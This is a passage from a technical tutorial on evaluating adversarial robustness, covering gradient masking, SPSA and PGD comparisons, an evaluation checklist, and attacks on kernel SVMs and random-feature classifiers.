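### What SPSA found in 2018

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* appeared in the same month as the study of the ICLR defences and reached a similar conclusion. It repeated earlier evaluations of five defences and then attacked each more directly. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

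| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the earlier type of test | Direct attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | PGD | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 36% | gradients averaged over randomness | 1% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

Only JPEG compression and PixelDefend required SPSA. The denoising network was fully differentiable, and PGD defeated it when applied to the denoiser and classifier together. Its designers had tested it only with adversarial images transferred from the undefended classifier, so their test never used the defended model's gradients.

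SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 10% and BPDA reduced it to 9%, although the implementations differed. These results support each other because the two attacks get their directions from different information.

Adversarial training with PGD was the only defence in the table that the direct attack did not weaken. SPSA was a slightly weaker attack than PGD, and it succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy below the published figure either.

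### When query estimates help

SPSA can also overestimate robustness. Gomes measured the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial Interpolation is a published defence, and "gradient clipping" means limiting the size of weight updates during otherwise ordinary training.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.5% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
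| FGSM training, collapsed | 78% | 73% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PGD training | 66% | 35% | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |
| Gradient clipping | 93% | 54% | 11.5% | 41% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76% | 73.5% | 73% | 39% |

SPSA exposes the collapsed network, but so does PGD. Only a single long step fails on it.

An evaluator who relied on SPSA would report 41% robust accuracy for the network with gradient clipping, which has none. Part of the error comes from SPSA's ordinary inefficiency. Gomes ran SPSA for 15 steps with 256 samples per step, and these settings also left the PGD-trained network with 11.5 percentage points more accuracy than AutoAttack did. The gap for gradient clipping is much larger, and Gomes does not isolate its cause.

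PGD and SPSA give almost the same robust accuracy for Adversarial Interpolation, and both estimates are at least 34 points too high. PGD computes the gradient and SPSA estimates it, but both search the same loss surface and can get stuck in the same places.

Randomizing a classifier's answers can defeat query attacks even when gradient attacks work well. Boytsov and colleagues built a classifier that passes each query to one of three ordinary networks, chosen at random. PGD reduced its accuracy to 2%, but accuracy was still 76% under Square Attack and 66% under PGD with finite differences. The two queries used to compute a central difference may reach different networks. If those networks' margins differ by 1 at the same input, a step of 0.001 produces a false slope of about 500. When each network also had a denoiser in front of it, accuracy was 89% under ordinary PGD, 74% under Square Attack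 and 64% under PGD with finite differences. PGD that ignored the denoisers reduced accuracy to 3%.

Designers can also build defences specifically against query attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that shapes the gradient information an attacker can extract from a model's scores. It reports lower success rates for four attacks with no loss of clean accuracy, though each prediction takes about 15% more computing time. This may be useful protection for an online service, but a lower success rate alone does not show that adversarial examples are rarer. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness.

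Query estimates help when the model's own gradient is missing, or is misleading only over distances shorter than the difference step. They work only if the model gives the same answer when the attacker repeats a query. If the scores are flat or misleading over the length of the step, the estimate fails for the same reason as the gradient.

### Checking an evaluation

Carlini and colleagues give a long checklist for evaluations, but warn that it is neither necessary nor sufficient and that some completely ineffective defences would pass every item. Papers still use such checks as evidence. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses its model's behaviour under stronger attacks to argue that the defence does not depend on gradient masking. The five checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

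### 1. Compare PGD with FGSM

PGD should find at least as many errors as FGSM at the same budget. If FGSM finds more, PGD has got stuck, has unsuitable settings or contains a bug, and the evaluator should fix the problem before going further. Plotting the loss usually helps to find the cause, since the loss should rise at almost every step.

If PGD finds far more errors than FGSM, the FGSM result is useless as an estimate of robustness, but the PGD result may be sound. A large gap does not prove that training has distorted the gradients, because Gomes's ordinary network, which had no defence, fell from 43% accuracy under FGSM to 0% under PGD.

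The evaluator should then keep doubling the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they mention a case that needed a million.

A defense can pass this check even when PGD is not moving in a useful direction. Adversarial Interpolation passes, with 76% accuracy under FGSM and 73.5% under PGD, although its robust accuracy is at most 39%.

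### 2. Compare gradient-free and gradient-based attacks on each input

The evaluator runs SPSA or Square Attack, plus a label-only attack, on the same images as PGD, and counts the images that only a gradient-free attack breaks. Comparing overall accuracy can miss these images. Suppose PGD breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100 and Square Attack breaks images 31 to 80. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, but Square Attack found adversarial examples for 30 images that PGD failed to break.

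A few such images are normal because the searches involve chance, but a large number is strong evidence of masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) found this pattern in a defence that compresses images before classifying them. One compression model resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed under black-box attacks and under attacks that took gradients from a substitute for the compression step. Another model, which produces more realistic images, lost little accuracy under any of these attacks.

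Gradient-free attacks usually do somewhat worse than gradient-based ones on a model without gradient masking. Boytsov and colleagues measured the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as 53% under a finite-difference attack and 42% under a gradient attack. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used far more queries, running SPSA with 8,192 samples in each of 40 steps, and reported 64.9% accuracy, compared with 61.1% under PGD. SPSA beat PGD on relatively few images.

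A weak gradient-free attack passes this check automatically. On an undefended network that Gomes had trained only briefly, accuracy was 12% under SPSA and 0% under PGD. The evaluator should therefore first confirm that the attack breaks an undefended model. If the classifier is random, the evaluator should also test it with the randomness fixed. Even a well-tuned attack can miss the same adversarial examples as PGD, as Adversarial Interpolation shows.

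### 3. Increase the budget

A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under the best attack cannot rise as the budget grows. If measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed errors that it found with smaller changes. Accuracy must also fall to the level of guessing once the attacker can turn every image grey.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a failure in tests of two classifiers trained on a mix of clear and ambiguous marks. The table shows their accuracy under APGD.

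| Budget | Linear SVM, cross-entropy | Linear SVM, margin | ResNet-20, cross-entropy | ResNet-20, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 0% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

With the cross-entropy objective, ResNet-20's accuracy almost quadruples as the attack budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255. It is still 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole image.

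If accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation budget grows, the attack works at large budgets, but it may still miss adversarial examples at smaller ones. PGD reduced the accuracy of Gomes's gradient-clipping network to 11.5% at a budget of 8/255, 4% at 16/255 and 0% with no limit. AutoAttack reduced it to 0% at 8/255.

### 4. Change the objective

The same table shows why the evaluator should repeat the attack with at least two objectives, including the margin between scores. With cross-entropy, ResNet-20 seems more robust than the SVM at 16/255 and 32/255. With the margin, ResNet-20 drops to zero while the SVM stays at about 50%.

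If attacks with different objectives give very different results, at least one of them is failing. The first cause to suspect is saturated probabilities, and recomputing the loss from scores or log-probabilities often fixes the problem. An untargeted attack can also fail where targeting each wrong class in turn would succeed, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both.

The scores may have misleading gradients even if all objectives give the same result, because changing the objective alters only the final stage of the calculation. Every objective uses the same gradients from the layers below. AutoAttack's gradient attacks use several objectives but still left 75% accuracy on Boytsov's model with the denoiser.

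### 5. Take the worst case over all attacks

The evaluator finally combines the attacks image by image. An image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack:

accuracy = mean over images of (minimum over attacks of 1 if correct, 0 if not)

Suppose PGD fails on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and Square Attack fails on images 3 to 7. The model's accuracy is then 40% under PGD and 50% under Square Attack. Only images 3 and 4 are classified correctly under both attacks, so the combined accuracy is 20%. Reporting only the stronger attack, PGD, would give 40%, twice the combined accuracy.

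An error in any one attack can make the combined result too low, so the evaluator should save every altered image and use a separate program to measure its change from the original, check its pixel range and run the original classifier on it. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) adopted this practice in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* after a mistake in an earlier version of their work. Each stage of their attack had measured its allowed change from the previous stage's output rather than from the original image, so the final changes were up to ten times too large.

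The corrected attack still defeated most of the defence, which combines predictions from different layers and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and improved the attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
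| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a margin-based loss | 11.3% |
| Worst case over this and a second team's attack | 10.9% |

The largest single reduction came from attacking a version of the model with a different rule for combining the layers' predictions, then testing the resulting images on the real model. A standard attack package could not have included this step, because it depends on the design of this particular model. Carlini and colleagues call such tailored attacks "adaptive" and consider them the most important part of an evaluation.

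Two simpler tests had already shown that the original evaluation was too weak. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, which largely disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the randomness fixed. They also ran the test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, in which every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, but the original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

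If the worst-case accuracy is low and the saved images pass inspection, the classifier is not robust at that budget, regardless of its gradients. High worst-case accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. One of Boytsov's random ensembles, built from adversarially trained networks with denoisers, kept 90.8% accuracy under a combination of gradient attacks and Square Attack. Its accuracy fell to 18.2% on images made by attacking the same networks without their denoisers and then transferred to the ensemble.

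## Testing a kernel classifier

An evaluator who has the weights of a kernel machine can compute its gradient from a formula and run FGSM or PGD, as with a neural network. But the gradient can be too small for score queries to detect, or it can lead away from the decision boundary. Both problems get worse as the kernel gets narrower, so a narrow kernel can make an attack fail without moving the boundary any further from the input.

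### The gradient of a Gaussian-kernel score

Papers on kernel SVMs usually replace the width σ with the precision γ = 1/(2σ²). A larger γ means a narrower kernel, and γ = 0.5 means a width of 1. A two-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel has the score

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

The weight αᵢ is positive for training points labelled +1 and negative for those labelled −1, and b is a constant. Differentiating with respect to the input gives

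∇f(x) = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x)

Each term of the gradient lies along the line between the input and one training point. To lower the score, an attacker moves against the gradient, away from positive training points and towards negative ones. At distance r, the length of a term is |αᵢ| times 2γ·r·exp(−γr²). This length is greatest at one kernel width and more than 30,000 times smaller at five. With a Laplacian kernel, the length is |αᵢ| times exp(−r/σ)/σ, which at five widths is still 0.7% of its greatest value.

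### Flat regions

Two random MNIST digits are about 10 apart. If an input is that far from the nearest training point, a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.5 gives the two a similarity of exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². If this training point has a weight of −1, all the others are too far away to matter, and b = 0.3, the score is 0.3 minus the similarity. The classifier errs once the input is within 1.55 of the training point.

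The formula gives a gradient of length 2 × 10⁻²¹. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold values down to about 10⁻³⁸ at full precision, so the signs are correct and a gradient-sign step moves every pixel in the right direction by the full ε. An attack that takes steps proportional to the gradient would leave the image almost unchanged. Dividing the gradient by its length fixes this.

Score queries don't show the attacker which way to move the input. Moving it 0.1 closer to the training point raises the similarity to 5 × 10⁻²², but 0.3 minus either the old or the new similarity is exactly 0.3 in 32-bit arithmetic, so every difference is zero. The score starts to change only within about 6 of the training point. With 64-bit scores the distance is 8.7, which is still closer than the attacker's input. An evaluator who uses SPSA to check PGD therefore gets a worse result than the true gradient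 gives, which is the reverse of what happens when a model's gradients are masked.

If the score has no constant b, floating-point arithmetic preserves its tiny differences, but converting the scores to softmax probabilities removes them. Beyond a distance of about 14, the similarity becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the formula also gives a gradient of zero.

### Wrong directions

An exact gradient can also point the wrong way. Consider an input x with a single feature, a positive training point at 1 and a negative one at 3, with weights of 1 and −1 and no constant:

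f(x) = exp(−γ(x − 1)²) − exp(−γ(x − 3)²)

The decision boundary is at x = 2 for every value of γ, because that point is equally far from both training points. An input at 0 therefore always has a minimal distortion of 2, but the slope at 0 depends on γ.

| γ | Slope at x = 0 | Direction that lowers the score | Result of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.10 | right | crosses the boundary at 2 |
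| 0.137 | 0 | none | does not start |
| 0.5 | +0.57 | left | never reaches the boundary |

At γ = 0.5 the positive training point dominates the gradient, so the attacker moves away from it, which also takes the attacker away from the negative point. The score falls towards zero but stays positive.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, derive the precision at which a feature's slope changes sign. For two training points on the same side of the input, with weights of size α₁ and α₂, it is

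γ = [log(α₁(x₁ − x)) − log(α₂(x₂ − x))] / (‖x − x₁‖² − ‖x − x₂‖²)

In the example this gives (log 1 − log 3)/(1 − 9) = 0.137.

Gradient estimates do not help here. At γ = 0.5, a central difference has the right sign only if its step is at least 1.99, almost the whole distance to the boundary. SPSA and PGD would therefore give the same wrong result. Bisection between the input and the negative training point needs only labels and finds the boundary at 2.

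### An early claim of resistance

Goodfellow and colleagues called radial-basis networks "naturally immune" because their confidence drops sharply on the images that they get wrong. These networks are close relatives of kernel machines. The one they tested gives each class a high probability only near a learned centre. At an l-infinity budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM had the following effects:

| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
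|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (piecewise linear) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial-basis network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The radial-basis network's average confidence on clean images was 60.6%. Its confidence was lower on the altered images, so a service that rejects low-confidence inputs could catch them. Robust accuracy, however, counts a wrong label as an error at any confidence.

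The 55.4% error rate is a lower bound on what an attacker could cause, and the true maximum may be much higher. If FGSM moves an image away from the centre of its own class without bringing it near another, all the probabilities end up low, as in the one-feature example. An attack that moves the image towards another class's centre might cause more errors, and the classifier might make them with more confidence. Radial-basis units also generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper radial-basis networks, the versions that resisted attack had high error even on their training data.

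### Pulling the search towards the other class

Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. Their attacker wants a classifier to accept a malicious input as legitimate. Plain descent on the score can end in a flat region far from all the training data, so they add a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate examples:

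minimise f(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h), within a distance limit

The sum runs over n legitimate examples, h is the width of the density estimate, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Each step has a fixed length, so a small gradient does not slow the attack. Implemented as printed, the stopping rule ends the search after the first step that lowers the objective, presumably because the two values in the difference are swapped.

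The density term can be wider than the classifier's kernel, so it can affect the descent at distances where the score is misleading. In the one-feature example with γ = 0.5, adding a term centred on the negative point, with a precision of 0.05 and a weight of 4, changes the slope at 0 from +0.57 to −0.19. Descent then moves right and crosses the boundary.

Biggio and colleagues tested the method on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Each feature counts how often a keyword occurs in the file's structure. The attacker can add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear SVM. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel took more additions to evade under plain descent. Adding the density term made attacks on the Gaussian SVM with γ = 1 succeed much more often. It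 made attacks on the linear SVM succeed less often, because a linear score already gives the best direction and the extra term pulls the attack away from it.

Part of the Gaussian SVM's apparent advantage therefore came from the search failing. Success rates were only slightly lower when the attacker did not have the real weights and instead trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target.

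### How kernel width changes attack success

Han and Rubinstein measured how the width of a Gaussian kernel affects SVMs. For their two-digit tests, they trained on the images of those two digits in a 10,000-image subset of MNIST. An attack succeeded if the SVM mislabelled the image within 30 gradient steps. The table shows results for separating 1s from 2s.

| γ | Width σ | Clean accuracy | 1s turned into 2s | 2s turned into 1s |
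|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 99.5% | 100% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.125 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

For 1s, most of the fall in attack success happens between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.125, where clean accuracy barely changes. For 2s, attack success drops sharply at a much smaller γ, so at γ = 0.05 the same SVM seems completely fragile for 1s and fairly robust for 2s. The SVM at γ = 0.5 also had a different regularisation setting, though Han and Rubinstein found that this setting mattered much less than γ.

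The success rate fell similarly for other pairs of digits, for USPS (handwritten digits scanned from envelopes) and for a spam filter. The fall was more gradual on the spam data, where attacks that turned ordinary emails into spam succeeded 61.7% of the time at γ = 0.2 and 9.9% at γ = 100. Attacks on linear SVMs trained on MNIST succeeded 100% of the time.

Han and Rubinstein scale each step so that the most-changed pixel moves by at least five grey levels. If they used this rule in all their experiments, as they seem to have done, small gradients alone could not have stopped the attack. It more likely failed because its steps went in the wrong direction.

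They also propose predicting attack success without running an attack, by measuring the share of support vectors (training points with non-zero weights) that lie within 2/√γ of a support vector from the other class. For turning 1s into 2s, this share falls from 100% at γ = 0.05 to 35% at γ = 0.125 and 0.1% at γ = 0.5, roughly in line with attack success. The method is less reliable on USPS, where the share for turning 1s into 0s at γ = 0.06 was 98.3% but only 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Even an accurate prediction would show only whether gradient descent gets stuck, not how far away the boundary is.

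### Following the ratio of two scores

With ten digits, the SVM computes a score for each class. Han and Rubinstein's gradient-descent attack lowers the top score f₁, and it can fail because the second-highest score f₂ falls at the same time. Their alternative lowers the ratio f₁/f₂, whose gradient is

∇(f₁/f₂) = (∇f₁ − (f₁/f₂)·∇f₂) / f₂

When both scores are positive, a step against this gradient lowers f₁ and raises f₂, with f₁/f₂ times as much weight on raising f₂ as on lowering f₁. If f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1, the ratio is 9. An attack on the margin f₁ − f₂ would weight the two gradients equally.

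| Target | Clean accuracy | Success when lowering f₁ | Success when lowering f₁/f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian SVM, γ = 0.05 | 87% | 92% | 100% |
| MNIST, Gaussian SVM, γ = 0.5 | 95% | 24% | 100% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| USPS, Gaussian SVM, γ = 0.5 | 95% | 38.2% | 71.2% |
| MNIST, radial-basis network | – | 79.9% | 74.1% |

The ratio attack succeeded every time on MNIST SVMs with γ from 0.01 to 10. At γ = 0.5, the total change to an image (its l1 norm) averaged about 18, compared with about 20 for the linear SVMs, so the SVM that had resisted 76% of the gradient-descent attacks was no harder to fool than a linear one. On ten-digit MNIST, a less smooth kernel therefore increased resistance only to gradient-descent attacks, although Yadav and colleagues cite Han and Rubinstein as showing that such a kernel substantially increases robustness.

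The attack is weaker on USPS because the second score there is always negative, so the formula raises both scores instead of lowering the first. An evaluator could add the same constant to every score to make them all positive, which changes no labels. But a very large constant makes the two weights nearly equal and turns the ratio attack back into a margin attack.

Negative scores also limit attacks that need a particular wrong label. On MNIST, the attack rarely turned other digits into 0s, because the score for 0 was always negative. Turning the image into a 6 first and then into a 0 doubled the success rate.

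Han and Rubinstein argue that a margin attack would fail for the same reason as gradient descent, but they report no test of it, so the jump from 24% to 100% does not show that the ratio is better than the margin. The ratio attack is also useless with two classes, because f₂ = −f₁ and the ratio is always −1. The 1.5% success rate for turning 1s into 2s therefore comes only from gradient descent.

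Han and Rubinstein's transfer results give further evidence that the gradient was the problem. They trained five SVMs with γ = 0.5 on separate sets of images and used each as a substitute for the others. Ratio attacks built on one SVM fooled another 65% to 72% of the time within 15 steps. These attacks succeeded far more often than gradient descent did, even though only gradient descent used the target's weights.

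### Random-feature classifiers

A random-feature classifier avoids comparing each input with every training point. It relies on the fact that any continuous kernel that depends only on x − z, with K(x, x) = 1, is an average of cosine waves:

K(x, z) = average over ω of cos(ω·(x − z))

The vector ω is a frequency. It sets the direction of a wave across the input space and how tightly the wave is packed. Each kernel has its own probability distribution of frequencies. Drawing m of them at random and using the identity cos(a − b) = cos a·cos b + sin a·sin b gives a list of features:

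φ(x) = (cos(ω₁·x), …, cos(ωₘ·x), sin(ω₁·x), …, sin(ωₘ·x)) / √m

The dot product φ(x)·φ(z) approximates K(x, z), so a linear classifier trained on φ(x) approximates a kernel machine. Sriperumbudur and Szabó (2015) prove in *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features* that the largest error over any bounded region shrinks in proportion to 1/√m if the average squared length of the frequencies is finite.

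With 50,000 frequencies, the typical error in the similarity of two distant images is about 0.003. That is small for a similarity, but far larger than the true value of 2 × 10⁻²² in the flat-region example. Random features replace the flat regions of a Gaussian kernel with small fluctuations, so an attack may behave differently on the two models.

### A classifier that PGD could not break

Yadav and colleagues compared PGD with SPSA on two random-feature classifiers, each with 50,000 random features and trained with cross-entropy loss. The Laplacian classifier was tested on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST, and the Gaussian classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table shows their accuracy under l-infinity attacks.

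| Budget | Laplacian, PGD | Laplacian, SPSA | Gaussian, PGD | Gaussian, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% | 89.66% | 89.66% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% | 84.63% | 85.69% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% | 6.85% | 15.96% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% | 0.00% | 0.07% |

At 20/255, running only PGD would have overstated the Laplacian classifier's robust accuracy by at least 72 percentage points. SPSA estimated each gradient from only 16 random directions, yet it did far better than PGD, which used the exact gradient. This is strong evidence of gradient masking.

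The SPSA figures are themselves only upper bounds. They level off at about 8% instead of falling to zero, so SPSA may have got stuck on the remaining images.

For the Gaussian classifier, PGD was the stronger attack at every non-zero budget. The two columns come from different datasets and one random seed each, but Yadav and colleagues report the same contrast on three datasets, with both cross-entropy and square loss. Saturated probabilities cannot explain the gap, because SPSA attacked the same cross-entropy loss as PGD. The exact Laplacian kernel machine, which has no sampled frequencies, did not show the problem on KMNIST, since PGD beat SPSA there at every budget.

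### Do heavy-tailed frequencies explain it?

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the distribution of frequencies. According to *Random Fourier Features in Near-Linear Time* (2026), the frequencies of a Gaussian kernel of width 1 follow a standard Gaussian distribution. In 784 dimensions, nearly all have lengths between 25 and 31. The frequencies of a Laplacian kernel follow a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For the same width, about 8% are longer than 280 and 0.8% are longer than 2,800.

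A feature cos(ω·x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope is proportional to the length of ω. A feature with a very long ω therefore hardly affects the score but can dominate the gradient, like the fast sine wave that trapped PGD in the earlier example.

Using more features does not reduce the errors in the gradient, because the average of m Cauchy-distributed numbers is as widely spread as a single one. The errors in the similarity do average out. The Laplacian kernel also fails the condition that Sriperumbudur and Szabó place on frequencies, since a kernel that meets it is twice differentiable and the Laplacian kernel has a sharp corner where the two inputs coincide.

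We can estimate the size of the effect for one similarity between two 28 by 28 images, using a width of 1 and 50,000 frequencies.

| Kernel | Length of the true gradient at its steepest | Typical error of the random-feature gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Laplacian | 1 | 26 |
| Laplacian, smoothed by a difference step of 0.001 | 1 | 0.4 |

The last row shows how SPSA could succeed. Averaged over directions, a finite-difference step of h multiplies the slope of each wave by about exp(−h²‖ω‖²/2). Yadav and colleagues used a step of 0.001 for all budgets of 1/255 or more. This step leaves the slopes of waves with ‖ω‖ = 100 almost unchanged and removes those of waves with ‖ω‖ = 10,000.

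These figures support the heavy-tail explanation, but they describe only one similarity, whereas training gives each feature its own weight. The result also depends on the kernel width. Yadav and colleagues also suggest that Gaussian classifiers draw some large frequencies and that PGD recovers from them over several steps. But the largest of 50,000 Gaussian frequencies is only about 10% larger than average, so this recovery can make little difference.

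Changing the difference step would test the explanation. If it is right, SPSA should lose its advantage as the step shrinks towards zero. PGD should also start to work if the evaluator multiplies each wave's contribution to the gradient by exp(−h²‖ω‖²/2) but still checks the labels with the unmodified classifier.

### The order of tests for a kernel model

The first tests are cheap and help with choosing settings for the later ones.

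1. Measure distances before attacking. For each test image, compute the similarity to the nearest training point of every class. If these similarities are below about 10⁻⁷, 32-bit score queries will probably find no slope, and SPSA cannot serve as a check.
2. Run PGD on the margin in 64-bit arithmetic, with sign steps or steps of fixed length. Count the images whose gradient is exactly zero, and compute those again with the logarithms of the similarities.
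3. Aim at the other classes. Target each wrong class in turn, add a density term that is wider than the classifier's kernel, and try the ratio of scores if there are more than two classes.
4. Run a label-only attack that starts from training images of other classes. An exact kernel machine has to store its training points, so an evaluator with the model already has these images. Bisection towards the nearest few gives a first upper bound on the minimal distortion, and HopSkipJump can then reduce it. This is the most important test for a narrow kernel, because neither flat scores nor wrong slopes away from the boundary affect it.
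5. For a random-feature classifier, run SPSA with several difference steps, for example 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Also attack an exact kernel machine trained on the same data and transfer the altered images.
6. Repeat the whole set at several kernel widths, and count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. If accuracy under PGD rises as the kernel narrows but the label-only distances do not, the change in width has hidden the boundary from PGD without moving it away.

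## Comparing linear, kernel and neural classifiers

Two classifiers can differ in measured robustness because their decision boundaries differ, or because they were trained, tuned or attacked differently. A fair comparison of model families therefore keeps the data, clean accuracy, perturbation budget, tuning effort and attack strength the same. The two main comparisons, by Fawzi and colleagues and by Yadav and colleagues, each keep only some of these the same.

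### What to hold equal

Every model should have the same training images, test images and preprocessing. If one pipeline scales each image to length 1 and another does not, the same ε allows a different amount of change relative to the image's length.

Clean accuracy matters because it limits robust accuracy, and because a classifier can be stable but useless if it gives every input the same label. On KMNIST, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, Yadav and colleagues measured 87.3% robust accuracy for LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 86.7% for kernel ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel. Clean accuracy was 95.5% for LeNet and 92.6% for the kernel machine, so LeNet kept 91.5% of its correct answers and the kernel machine kept 93.6%. LeNet is the better choice for deployment at that budget, although the kernel machine loses a smaller share of its accuracy. An evaluator can separate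 robustness from clean accuracy by training the models to equal accuracy, or by measuring perturbation distances only on images that all of them classify correctly.

Accuracy curves can cross, so the classifiers should be compared at several attack budgets. Tuning them equally is harder. Yadav and colleagues searched 108 settings for fully connected networks, 40 for kernel ridge regression and 20 for kernel logistic regression, and used standard settings for LeNet. They then picked the model with the best clean accuracy on validation data. This leaves a kernel machine's measured robustness partly to chance, because a change of kernel width that barely affects clean accuracy can greatly change how often an attack succeeds, as Han and Rubinstein found with SVMs.

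The same attack code can be stronger against one model than another. A gradient-sign step on the margin is the best possible l-infinity attack on a two-class linear classifier, but a nonlinear classifier may be vulnerable to stronger attacks. Using identical settings therefore tends to make nonlinear models look more robust than they are. The evaluator should attack each model family with the methods most likely to break it and take the worst case for each image.

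### Limits for linear and quadratic classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues proved limits on the average l2 distance to the boundary that apply to a whole family, whatever the training method. For an error-free linear classifier with equally common classes and b = 0, this average is w·(μ₁ − μ₋₁) / (2‖w‖), where μ₁ and μ₋₁ are the average images of the two classes. That gives the earlier limit of half the distance between the class averages, which errors loosen:

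average distance ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₋₁‖ + 2MR

Here R is the error rate and M is the length of the longest image. Photographs of cars and aeroplanes vary so much that their averages are close together, so an accurate linear classifier must be fragile. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) similarly finds that, for two Gaussian classes, a robust linear classifier needs a much higher signal-to-noise ratio in the data than an accurate one.

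A quadratic classifier scores an image by a weighted sum of products of pixel pairs. Its limit depends on how much the average products differ between the classes. With equally common classes and no errors, it is

average distance ≤ 2√(K·‖C₁ − C₋₁‖ / 2)

The matrices C₁ and C₋₁ hold the average product of every pixel pair in each class. The norm is the sum of the singular values. K, which is at least 1, measures how strongly the classifier may favour one class. Two classes can have nearly the same average image but very different average pixel products, so this limit can be much higher than the linear one.

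In the earlier example of vertical and horizontal lines, a quadratic classifier is more robust than a linear one. Let x₁ and x₂ be the left column of a 2 by 2 image and x₃ and x₄ the right column. The quadratic score (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) is 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one. The faint brightness that the linear classifier relied on cancels within each bracket. To change the sign, an attacker has to bring one bracket to zero, which takes an l2 change of 0.71. For the best error-free linear classifier, the average change needed is 0.1 when the brightness is 0.05.

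This proves that a quadratic classifier can be more robust than every accurate linear one on a particular task. The upper bounds on robustness alone would not prove it, because a classifier may not reach its bound. For handwritten 4s and 5s scaled to length 1, the bounds are 0.14 for error-free linear classifiers and 1.4 for quadratic ones. The average distance from one of these images to the nearest image of the other digit is 0.72. The average distance to the decision boundary is therefore at most 0.72 for any classifier that labels all the images correctly, so the quadratic bound adds no further restriction.

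### Five support vector machines on two tasks

Fawzi and colleagues then measured the robustness of five SVMs. They used 2,000 training digits to distinguish 4 from 5 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, with every image scaled to length 1. The distances below are average l2 distances to a changed label. The noise columns give the length of random noise that changes the label 1% of the time.

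| SVM kernel | Digits: test error | Distance | Noise | Photographs: test error | Distance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 15.0% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | – | 16.0% | 0.04 | – |
| Gaussian, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | – | 13.1% | 0.06 | – |

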